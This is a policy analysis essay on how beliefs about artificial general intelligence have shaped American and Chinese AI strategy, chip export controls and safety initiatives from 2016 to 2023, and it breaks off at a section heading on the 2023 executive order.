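# How expectations of artificial general intelligence shape AI policy in Washington and Beijing

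## What AGI is and how belief in it can change a government's decisions

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that performs about as well as people on most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in almost every field. Neither term has an agreed exact definition, and specialists disagree about when such systems will exist. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given date), have said they expect AGI within a few years. Other specialists expect it around mid-century, or think the idea is too confused to put a date on.

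The dispute matters beyond computer science because the United States and China both treat AI as a matter of national strategy. Expecting AGI in 2028 rather than 2050 gives a government additional reasons to hoard chips, guard laboratories and move quickly. But a government may do all of this just to beat a rival in a valuable industry, even if its officials talk about AGI. In a 2026 opinion article for Asia Times, Jan Krikke complains that the United States increasingly builds its AI strategy around a concept it can neither define nor measure. This is harder to establish than he suggests, because the United States may mostly use the term to describe a strategy it would have followed anyway.

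### One word, several thresholds

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, collects eight definitions of AGI. (Language models drafted most of the text, which the researchers directed, checked and revised.) One definition, from the founding charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, describes AGI as systems that can do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. This economic standard doesn't specify which work counts or how much of it is "most".

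*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a psychological standard instead, defining AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides intelligence into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, and adapts the tests that psychologists give to people. On its scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. The models did well on tasks that required knowledge and badly at storing long-term memories. A further definition, "transformative AI", depends only on the AI's effects, which must change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

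Suppose a company builds a model that drafts contracts and writes software better than most professionals but cannot retain what it learned last week. It might well be AGI under OpenAI's definition. It would fall short of the psychological definition, and nobody could say whether it met the third until years of economic data had come in. Three advisers who agree on every fact about the model could therefore give a minister three different answers about whether it is AGI, depending on the definition each one uses.

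Defining AGI as "human-level" AI does not help much. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that people differ widely in ability, schooling and access to tools, and that there is no agreed set of tasks on which to compare them with a machine. Policymakers can work with rough comparisons, but without an agreed threshold each speaker can choose their own, and the speaker is often a company with a product. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that many definitions come from AI firms and favour the features of their own models. It also reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has suggested that some current models have already reached a kind of AGI, on the grounds that Anthropic's model Claude codes about as well as the company's best engineers.

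Official terms also cause confusion. Since 29 September 2026, the US executive branch has called AI in general "Super Intelligence", which has little to do with superintelligence as defined above. The Chinese policy phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) can mean either AGI or merely general-purpose AI.

These choices move the expected date by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues report, the median respondent saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047. For the full automation of labour, the median date was 2116. Such gaps arise partly because people confuse three events: a system with the capability first exists in a laboratory, firms and agencies put it to wide use, and the economy or the balance of power visibly changes. Officials worried about dangerous capabilities have to track what laboratories develop, while those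 planning job retraining can wait for changes in the labour market.

Sarma and colleagues also mention the most direct evidence that such beliefs alter advice. In policy exercises held in 2024, participants made dramatically different recommendations depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had. Participants in an exercise don't face the consequences of what they recommend, so this shows that beliefs influence advice, but not whether they change real decisions.

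### The spread of timelines in 2026

Timelines, or estimates of when AGI will arrive, range from 2027 to mid-century among those published in 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) are at the early end with *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast of 10 November from the AI Futures Project. They think that, unless somebody deliberately slows development, 2027 will probably bring AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could not have both. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. An expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May is at the late end. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), reports the panel's median date as 2050 for AI that beats the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work and costs no more than five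 times as much as a person. The two groups disagree about the speed of progress. Definitions explain little of this gap, because both thresholds are high and the early forecasters' is if anything higher.

Neither end of the range of forecasts deserves a government's full confidence. The AI Futures group has changed its mind repeatedly within a year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported hardly any change. The jump in November rested mainly on one report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. Ramez Naam counters in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that data from inside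 OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work than such forecasts imply. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), accepts the direction of the update but puts the chance of an automated researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Forecasters who expect slow progress have a poor recent record, though. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress most, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had himself argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and 18 months is a short test for a forecast about 2050. Still, the comparison makes it difficult to dismiss the companies' predicted dates for AGI as salesmanship.

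Officials who hear an AI executive's forecast of AGI are also hearing some salesmanship. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, moved his estimate for human-level AI to 2028 or 2029 in October 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). He has also acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously.

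### From a date to a vision

To decide how to respond to AGI, a government needs a shared vision of what AGI will be, when it will come and how it will affect power and wealth, because a date alone does not tell it what to do. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, scholars of science and society, developed the concept of the "sociotechnical imaginary" to describe visions of this kind. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) quotes Jasanoff's 2015 definition of these imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people believe science and technology can bring about.

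An imaginary is a picture of the future that many people share, that organisations build budgets and offices around, and that leaders express in speeches and strategies. A minister's private hunch that machines will soon outthink people becomes part of an imaginary once a ministry has a programme, a budget line and an annual summit that presuppose it. Jasanoff had desirable futures in mind, but visions of AGI also include feared ones, and Oldenburg and Papyshev extend the concept to cover these.

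A 2022 study by Bareis and Katzenbach compared AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, but they envisioned different futures depending on their politics, culture and economies. The study also found that governments become locked in to these visions because they have to show returns on money already spent and keep promises already made. A vision can therefore keep shaping policy after the evidence for it has weakened, and a decision made in 2026 may depend more on a commitment from years earlier than on current forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

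Oldenburg and Papyshev claim that these pictures narrow the options governments consider. Their evidence is three manifestos, one from a group that fears human extinction, one from an investor who wants AI developed without restraint, and one from an institute concerned with present-day harms. The manifestos show what each camp wants governments to do, but they can't show whether any government was influenced.

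### Three doctrines and the policies they imply

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert statements by what the speakers expect AI to do to the world. Its four authors, from ControlAI and Conjecture, themselves call for international coordination to contain the risks, but they document each doctrine with its supporters' words.

According to the dominance doctrine, superintelligence may come within a few years, and its operators will be able to control it. In this view, once AI systems can do AI research, each improvement speeds up the next, so even a small lead keeps growing. The leader uses this lead to develop new weapons, cyberattacks and missile defences until rivals can no longer resist or catch up, a position known as a decisive advantage. A government that accepts this argument has reason to try to build superintelligence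 first, deny its rivals advanced chips and protect its laboratories from spies. The doctrine's most influential American advocates took it up in 2024 and 2025.

Believers in the extinction doctrine accept nearly all of these claims about speed and power. But they think nobody knows how to keep a superintelligent system pursuing its operators' goals, and that nobody is on course to find out in time. They therefore expect that whoever builds one first would die along with everyone else. They favor an international agreement to halt or strictly limit development, because if one country stopped alone, the others would continue.

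The third view, which Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine, treats AI as a very important but ordinary technology. AI takes over many, perhaps most, human tasks, while states, markets and military balances keep working by familiar rules. On this view, governments should attend to the adoption of AI by firms, public services and the armed forces, and to lost jobs, concentrated wealth and faked media. They still compete with other countries, as they would over any major industry.

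Few people hold only one of these three views. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made statements that support each of them. He has argued that a temporary American lead could become durable, put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, and written at length about a future in which AI cures diseases while nations and economies carry on. An official who cites him could be drawing on any of these views.

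In *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, Webster (2025) sorts people who work on AI and national security into three camps and asks what Washington should do if each were right. Sprinters expect AGI soon and think the first country to reach it will probably stay ahead for good. On their view, Washington should build data centres as fast as the power supply allows, hoard chips, obstruct Chinese development and perhaps scrap a new fighter aircraft or attack submarine to pay for it. Marathoners expect AI to spread sector by sector, with no AGI by 2030 and possibly none ever. They would spend on running models cheaply across the economy, on the electricity grid and on allies. Sceptics think AGI is decades away, if it comes at all. They fear overbuilding and would rather buy ships and long-range weapons.

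Sprinters correspond closely to the dominance doctrine. Marathoners and sceptics both treat AI as an ordinary technology but give opposite advice on spending, so that doctrine does not determine how much a government should spend. Webster has no camp for extinction risk because he asked how the United States should compete, and a person who wants everyone to stop has no answer to that question. He recommends the marathon for now, with enough flexibility to speed up.

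### Four routes from belief to decision

Belief in AGI can change a government's decisions most simply by creating urgency. Officials who expect something to happen by a certain date try to act before it, and may skip consultation or testing to do so. The same date can support opposing policies. Lifland and colleagues use their 2027 forecast to call for an industry-wide pause, while a sprinter would use it to call for more data centres. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that promoters of AGI profit from this pressure. It says they create the impression that time is running out, and that hardly anyone can check their promise because it is vague and lies in the future. The paper is a theoretical work by a declared critic, and it overstates the difficulty of checking, given that Todd has since graded many forecasts. The criticism holds better for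 forecasts that don't define AGI. Lee makes that objection to the investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report*, whose 2026 edition predicts simply "AGI 2027".

A government may also come to believe that the winner takes all. In most industries the second-largest company can still do good business, but if a lead in AI compounds, second place is worth nothing, and almost any sacrifice to come first looks reasonable. Krikke counters that electricity and the internet spread across borders and rewarded the countries that applied them well, whoever had invented them. Those precedents are real, but electricity could not do research to improve itself. The disagreement depends on whether AI can, and there is no close historical parallel for that.

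Fear of catastrophe, by contrast, can lead a government to restrain its own companies as well as its rivals. Officials who worry about loss of control, or about AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction, may demand tests before release, tighten security or open talks with an adversary. Such fears do not always depend on AGI. Sarma and colleagues stress that dangerous abilities in biology or hacking may appear before AGI, however it is defined, so a rule against AI-assisted bioweapons can be justified by present models alone.

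AGI can also serve as a justification for a policy that officials already want, such as lighter regulation, larger subsidies or a harder line on China. Amadori and colleagues cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that private American interests have used the story of a race with China to attract resources and resist regulation. The people who make the AGI argument may believe it, but the policy would have gone ahead without it.

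A sentence in a speech such as "we must reach AGI before China" is consistent with three of these routes, so quotations alone are weak evidence for any one of them.

### A three-part test

Three questions help to separate a belief that changed a decision from one that decorated it.

If decision-makers cited AGI in a planning document or in testimony before they acted, that is better evidence that the belief influenced them than a reason given only in the press release or in a memoir a year later. The lack of any such statement is weaker evidence against that influence than it seems, because governments classify their security planning and much of the deliberation, especially in Beijing, stays out of public view.

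*Did the act require a sacrifice, and was it specific to AGI?* A government sacrifices nothing by adding a paragraph to a strategy, but it does by giving up export revenue, a weapons programme or an ally's goodwill. An act is specific to AGI if it would make little sense unless AGI were coming. Cancelling a fighter aircraft to pay for an AGI project, as Webster imagines, would meet both conditions. New power plants would meet the first because they are expensive, but hardly the second, since Webster's marathoners want them too.

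*Would ordinary economic or military rivalry have produced the same act?* This is the hardest question to answer because it concerns a history that did not happen. Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, observes that people who find superintelligence fanciful may still think that staying ahead in a "normal" strategic technology justifies at least some of the same measures. Research funding is a clear example. Sarma and colleagues recommend continuous investment in innovation whatever one believes about AGI timelines, so a larger research budget is almost no evidence of what officials expect. Analysts can narrow the answer by comparing the act with what the same government did before its officials spoke of AGI, and with what it did about technologies that inspire no such hopes.

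An act is strong evidence that belief in AGI mattered if the government gave AGI as its reason in advance, gave something up to act, and ordinary rivalry doesn't explain the act well. If only the first condition holds, the government more likely used AGI to justify a decision it made for other reasons. Many acts will fall between these cases, because belief in AGI can change the timing or scale of a measure that rivalry would eventually have produced. This test is strict, so it will tend to undercount them.

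## 2016–2021: national plans made when AGI seemed decades away

In October 2016, three months before Barack Obama left office, the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal departments. The council agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that nobody would achieve AGI, which it called "General AI", "for at least decades". In the covering letter, Obama's science adviser John Holdren and his chief technology officer Megan Smith called it "very unlikely" that machines would match people's broad intelligence within 20 years.

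The word "consensus" overstated the experts' agreement. In a footnote, the council acknowledged that their estimates ranged from 2030 to centuries away. It also cited a survey in which half the AI researchers saw at least an even chance of human-level AI by 2040, then only 24 years away. The council distrusted such dates because the field had a bad record of prediction, but that record is a reason to distrust any confident date, including a late one. In 1957, for example, the AI pioneer Herb Simon predicted that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, and it took 40.

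### The White House case for setting AGI aside

The council concluded that distant worries about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy". It also reasoned that the government should adopt "almost exactly the same policies" in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. It said officials should deal with present problems of security, privacy and safety, and fund research on longer-term capabilities.

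The council assumed that AGI was far off, and on that assumption its advice to learn from smaller problems first was sensible. But a government that expected superhuman systems in five years could not count on having time to do that. It might reasonably pay for laboratory security or emergency planning that would otherwise look wasteful.

The council also recommended a modest precaution in case AGI arrived sooner than expected. It wanted its AI subcommittee, which included the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency, to report regularly to senior officials on milestones in AI. It also wanted the government to follow milestones in other countries, and companies to tell the government when they expected to reach one soon. Researchers at the White House's workshops had suggested milestones that might show AGI was approaching, such as a robot that cleans a house as well as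 a person does, or a model that learns to translate English into Spanish and can then apply what it learned to writing poetry in Russian.

Some of the companies best placed to give such warnings were trying to build AGI. DeepMind, which Google owned, had pursued it since 2010, and OpenAI included that goal in its 2018 charter. Neither Washington nor Beijing made AGI a main goal of a national plan in these years.

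### Beijing after AlphaGo

AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that played the board game Go, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and China's Ke Jie in May 2017. Two months later, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. The matches can look like the cause of the plan, because Go comes from China and a foreign company had mastered it in public. *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) places the plan directly after AlphaGo's "stunning defeat" of a human champion.

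However, Chinese planning for AI was already under way. The *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, dates from May 2016. Its drafters wanted new momentum for growth and were carrying out the State Council's 2015 instructions for "Internet+", a campaign to spread the internet through the economy. By July 2017 the State Council wanted AI at "the national strategic level".

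AlphaGo may well have helped AI rise in rank, but it wasn't the only influence. The State Council pointed to developed countries that were adopting national AI strategies, and China was having an investment boom. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), an analysis by the plan's translators, describes investors with schedules full of meetings with chatbot start-ups and Shanghai metro advertisements for English lessons taught by AI.

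DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) sets out the plan's goals in three steps:

| By | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Major theoretical breakthroughs, with some technologies leading the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's primary centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

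The sums are targets for the size of an industry, not government spending. Bloomberg's *China bets big on artificial intelligence* (2017) put the 2025 target for the core industry at $59 billion. At the same exchange rate, the 2030 target is nearly $150 billion.

None of the three steps includes AGI. The phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* appears once in the plan, in a list of research topics, where Chan translates the item as "data-driven AGI mathematical models and theories". DigiChina's translators wrote "data-driven common AI data models and theories", so an American official reading their version in 2017 would not have seen AGI there. The State Council also wanted more ambitious research, for example on computing modelled on the brain and on combined human and machine systems whose learning and reflection "approach or exceed human intelligence levels". A determined reader could find an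 interest in AGI in these passages, but they set no date for achieving it, while the plan set targets in yuan for the industry.

Vice minister of science and technology Wang Zhigang explained the plan's title in similarly practical terms. He said the "new generation" of AI meant deep learning, collaboration between people and machines, and the merging of several disciplines, according to Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017).

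In October 2018 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, devoted a regular study session to AI. *发达国家人工智能发展经验以及中国的借鉴* ("Developed countries' experience in AI development and lessons for China"), by Du, Chen and Hu, quotes Xi Jinping's remarks at the session. He called AI a strategic technology that would lead a new round of scientific revolution and industrial change. He said it had a strong "lead goose" effect, meaning that other industries would follow it, and he expected it to affect the international political and economic order. These claims treat AI as the leading sector of an economy, a description that could once have applied to electricity or railways.

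### How the American race with China began

The Chinese plan alarmed Americans almost at once. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published by the online publication Transformer, traces American fears of losing such a race to 2017, when China set its goal for 2030. Booz Allen, a consultancy and defence contractor, and the think tank CSIS placed a sponsored article in The Atlantic that described the United States as "at the precipice of another defining moment in history". They thought the contest might matter more than the space race had.

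Company leaders and officials soon cited the rivalry with China in other arguments too. In 2018 Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misuse of users' data. He warned that if Congress restricted technologies such as facial recognition, American firms would fall behind Chinese ones. A year later the defense secretary, Mark Esper, cited China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the armed forces.

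Transformer argues that the race served those who promoted it, and its examples support that. Booz Allen sold services to the government, and Zuckerberg was trying to avoid regulation. But they hadn't invented China as a rival. The State Council had called AI "a new focus of international competition" and had justified its own plan partly by what foreign governments were doing. Each country could now cite the other's strategy as a reason for its own. This required only a rival and a valuable industry, not an expectation of AGI, and Zuckerberg's own example was facial recognition, which is a long way from AGI.

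On 11 February 2019 President Trump signed the Executive Order on Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence. The Pentagon released a summary of its AI strategy the next day, warning that failing to adopt AI would leave the country with outdated systems, weaker alliances and less access to markets.

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) through a defence bill. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired the 15-member commission, which included executives from companies that sell AI. Its final report, approved in March 2021, was blunt about China: "[W]e must win the AI competition" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2021). According to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021), the commission wanted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. Transformer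 reports that it also asked for five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties with commercial suppliers and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

The commissioners saw this competition as involving many technologies rather than a single invention. NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, an introductory chapter, describes AI as "a constellation of technologies". The executive summary of NSCAI's *Final Report* rejects the comparison that Booz Allen and CSIS had made, stating that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon". A country's effort to have its agencies use a family of technologies well has no end point comparable to a moon landing, and a country that comes second may still benefit.

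This may also explain why the commissioners were less hostile to trade than their language about winning suggests. South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China* quotes their view that the United States could compete without "severing all technology commerce", and that cutting ties drastically could badly hurt Americans. Someone who expected the first country with AGI to dominate the others permanently would have found this view harder to accept.

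Booz Allen welcomed the report anyway. In its published response, the firm said AI had gone from a "luxury good" to a necessity and repeated the warning that the nation risked falling behind in the competition "to harness AI".

### Four governments' strategies compared

*Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2021) is the best systematic study of what governments imagined about AI in these years. Bareis and Katzenbach analysed 14 texts, five from the United States and three each from China, France and Germany. The Chinese texts include the 2017 plan. The American ones range from the summary of a 2018 White House summit to the 2019 executive order and a 2021 announcement by the Biden administration. They first read all the texts closely without sorting them by country, then grouped the recurring themes, and finally examined how the themes fitted together into an argument.

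All four governments presented AI as inevitable and argued that the nation needed leadership because rivals were already moving and the outcome was uncertain. They differed on what AI should be used for. German officials wanted it in manufacturing, within ethical limits. President Macron of France presented it as a humanist project in the tradition of Descartes. The Trump administration promised that free markets would empower American workers. Chinese planners, as Bareis and Katzenbach read them, saw AI as a means of keeping social order, and the 2017 plan does describe future systems that "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner".

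AGI isn't among the themes the paper identifies in the national strategies. Its theoretical discussion mentions "general AI" as an example of a myth whose arrival always seems imminent. Governments apparently didn't need to invoke AGI, because international competition was enough to make AI sound inevitable and urgent.

The comparison's American texts leave out the 2016 White House report, an important gap here because officials gave an explicit judgement on AGI in it. The remaining American texts are mostly from the Trump administration, and one of them, a summit summary, is an odd match for a Chinese cabinet plan. The method is also interpretive and gives little weight to budgets and rules, so it can't establish the paper's further claim that governments lock themselves into the futures they promise.

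Katzenbach himself called the papers' effect on policy "hard to evaluate for now" in *I miss imaginaries that spell out ideas of AI*, Nova's (2019) interview with him about the project on the website of HIIG, a Berlin research institute. *Negotiating AI(s) futures*, a later work he co-wrote, also qualifies the idea of one vision per country. Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng interviewed people from industry, government, universities, the media and civil society in the United States, China and Germany, and found competing visions within each country.

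### Applying the three-part test

The Obama White House openly considered AGI and decided that it should not drive policy. Only its advice to watch for milestones was specific to AGI, and watching takes little effort. The belief that AGI was distant probably let officials concentrate on privacy, jobs and self-driving cars, though they would have had to deal with those anyway.

China's planners also mentioned AGI in this period, as one research topic among dozens. Their industrial targets implied real costs, but the pursuit of economic growth and competition with other countries are enough to explain them. The earlier "Internet+" plan supports this reading, because it shows the government promoting AI across industry before making it a strategic priority. Officials in Beijing may have given AGI more weight in private than in the published text, but the plan's targets can be explained without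 assuming that.

NSCAI's proposals come closest to requiring a sacrifice. Tighter controls on chip-making machines would cost American suppliers sales, and a fivefold increase in Pentagon AI spending would take money from other uses. Some of the people involved may have had AGI in mind. According to Transformer, commissioner Jason Matheny had researched existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. But the commission publicly justified its proposals by pointing to rivalry with China, and a reader who thought AGI impossible could have accepted the whole argument.

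By 2021, Americans were already calling for victory over China in AI, much larger defence budgets and controls on chip-making equipment, and they had reasons for all three that did not depend on AGI. Later officials who took up the same measures while talking about AGI may have believed what they said about it, but the measures alone can't show that they did. A sudden change in the timing, scale or target of the measures would be better evidence.

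## 2022–January 2025: chip controls and security policy under Biden

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration cut China off from the most powerful AI chips and from much of the equipment for making them. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had asked for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment a year and a half earlier. The commission had wanted a lead of at least two generations over China in chips, but the administration now wanted the biggest lead it could get. The controls came less than eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few people in Washington talked about AGI.

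### How the 2022 chip controls work

Export controls are government limits on sales abroad. To ship a controlled item, a company must apply for a licence, in this case from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which wrote the rule. The bureau set a "presumption of denial" for advanced chips bound for China, so officials refuse most applications.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for chips that met both of two thresholds. The first was a score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations a chip could perform each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The second was the ability to exchange at least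 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips.

The data limit suggests that the drafters had AI in mind. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and a fast chip with slow connections spends much of its time waiting for data. A limit on connection speed therefore restricts chips for AI data centres but not most chips for video games. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training AI, only just reached both limits. Its successor, the H100, far exceeded the first limit.

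The bureau also claimed authority over chips made in foreign factories that use certain American software or technology. Without that provision, a Chinese firm could have designed its own AI chip and paid a Taiwanese factory to make it.

Further controls were meant to stop China from making substitutes at home. American suppliers needed a licence to equip any Chinese factory that made processors of the 16/14-nanometre generation or better, or memory chips above set limits. American citizens also needed a licence to help such a factory, even if none of the equipment was American. Officials were more lenient with plants in China owned by American or allied companies, judging each application on its merits.

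### Why the administration acted

The bureau justified the rule on military grounds. It wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military decisions, run autonomous systems, and model nuclear explosions and missiles, and was using AI to monitor its citizens. It mentioned China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, but it did not give AGI as a reason.

Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had made a broader case at a technology summit. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said the United States had previously tried to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" in key technologies, but that this was no longer enough. In foundational technologies "such as advanced logic and memory chips", he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to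 the controls from a Washington think tank, later applied the phrase to AI, which makes his statement sound more like a call for a race to AGI than it was. Sullivan listed AI as one of several computing technologies, and he ranked that group alongside biotechnology and clean energy.

Someone could want the largest possible lead because they expected AGI soon, or because they thought every modern weapon and industry depended on chips. Sullivan's argument was closer to the second. He had also just seen export controls hurt Russia, which he said was putting chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He concluded that controls could wear down an adversary's forces over time as well as prevent the sale of particular goods.

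The timing also had ordinary causes. *Walling Off China* (The Wire China, 2025) reports that former officials said they wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy H100s. In August 2022 House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and China responded with warships and missile tests. One former official said this created an "enabling environment" and made steps already under way more urgent, though the controls were not a direct response to it. Also in August, the administration privately told Nvidia that it would need licences for the A100 and H100.

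Some of the people who pushed for the controls were probably thinking further ahead. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher, interviewed more than ten former officials and experts for the WIRED article *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China’s AI Future*. He reports that officials feared China might reach important thresholds in AI first. Alan Estevez, who ran the bureau, recalls that two White House officials, Tarun Chhabra and Jason Matheny, raised the controls with him over breakfast soon after he took the job in spring 2022. Matheny was the former NSCAI commissioner with a background in existential risk. Estevez also remembers the White House wanting to restrict more items than the Commerce Department did.

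Sources disagree on how much the chip controls reflected belief in AGI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* treats the fear that China would reach AGI first as a cause of the October 2022 rule. Chan writes that the race to AGI "later became" a key rationale for the controls, which fits the documents better.

Under the three-part test, the 2022 controls did require a sacrifice. Nvidia warned investors that August that the licence requirement put about $400 million of sales at risk in a single quarter, and the administration acted before its allies had agreed to similar limits. But the administration didn't cite AGI in public beforehand, and military rivalry with China explains most of what it did. Rivalry explains less well why it went from seeking a limited lead to seeking an unlimited one within about 18 months. Expectations about AI probably contributed to that shift, alongside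 the lesson of Russia, but the public evidence doesn't show that officials expected AGI in particular.

### What ChatGPT changed

ChatGPT let officials try a language model for themselves. In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, and on 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field. Company leaders had given such warnings before, but officials could no longer easily dismiss them as a minority view among specialists.

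Transformer reports that key members of the Biden administration grew more concerned about AGI after ChatGPT, and that the main claims of the dominance doctrine spread among policymakers. But much of its evidence is indirect. It cites the donors behind research groups that advised the government, and a January 2025 Axios article reporting that Biden's senior officials kept returning to the subject of China. Those officials may have wanted to beat China in AI without expecting AGI.

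The influence of fears about catastrophe is easier to document. On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government held a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration. They recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models, through either deliberate misuse or loss of control. They used the term "frontier AI" rather than AGI, so governments that disagreed about AGI could sign the same text.

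Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute around the time of the summit. These government teams would test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping people make biological weapons. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets measurement standards. The institute could not block a release and depended on companies for access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic formally agreed to provide access in August 2024.

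Rivalry with China does not explain these steps well. A government that cared only about beating China would probably not have signed a declaration on shared dangers alongside it, or spent public money looking for faults in its own companies' products. Officials had also stated their fears before they acted. But the steps required little sacrifice, and testing whether AI can help make bioweapons makes sense whether or not AGI is coming. Bletchley and the institutes are therefore good evidence that belief in dangerous AI changed decisions, but weaker evidence that expectations of AGI did.

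### The 2023 revision of the chip controls

After the 2022 rule, Nvidia made versions of its chips for China with slower connections, which put them below the data limit. On 17 October 2023, the bureau closed this gap by dropping the data limit, as the National Law Review explains, and adding a measure of "performance density", the speed score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

Density matters because a buyer can replace one large chip with several small ones. Three chips that each score 1,600 add up to the original limit of 4,800, but they pack as much performance into each square millimetre as the large chip did. Mondaq, a legal news site, gives the full thresholds:

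| Rule | A chip needed a licence if |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Its speed score was at least 4,800 and it exchanged at least 600 gigabytes a second |
| October 2023, most powerful chips | Its score was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92 |
| October 2023, next tier | Its score was 2,400 to just under 4,800 with a density of 1.6 to just under 5.92, or at least 1,600 with a density of 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

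The next tier applied only to chips for data centres, and sellers could export some of these after notifying the government. The bureau also extended the licence requirement to many more countries, to stop Chinese buyers from obtaining chips through them. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), the bureau wanted to prevent Chinese-owned companies from training AI models in data centres abroad. Nvidia responded with the H20, a chip that fell just under the new limits and later became the subject of a political dispute.

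The official reasons for the controls had changed as well. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security had mostly described chips as tools for weapons design and military data processing. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it wrote that AI models trained on advanced chips could themselves improve the design and use of weapons. The trade publication Export Compliance Daily also quotes the bureau as saying that the old limits had missed chips "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

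Experience with generative AI affected the wording of the controls and probably their reach. But the revision was also meant to close the gap that Nvidia had found in the first rule, which any government that had imposed that rule would have wanted to do. The bureau still justified the revision by citing military uses of AI, which don't require AGI.

### Why the 2023 executive order set a compute threshold

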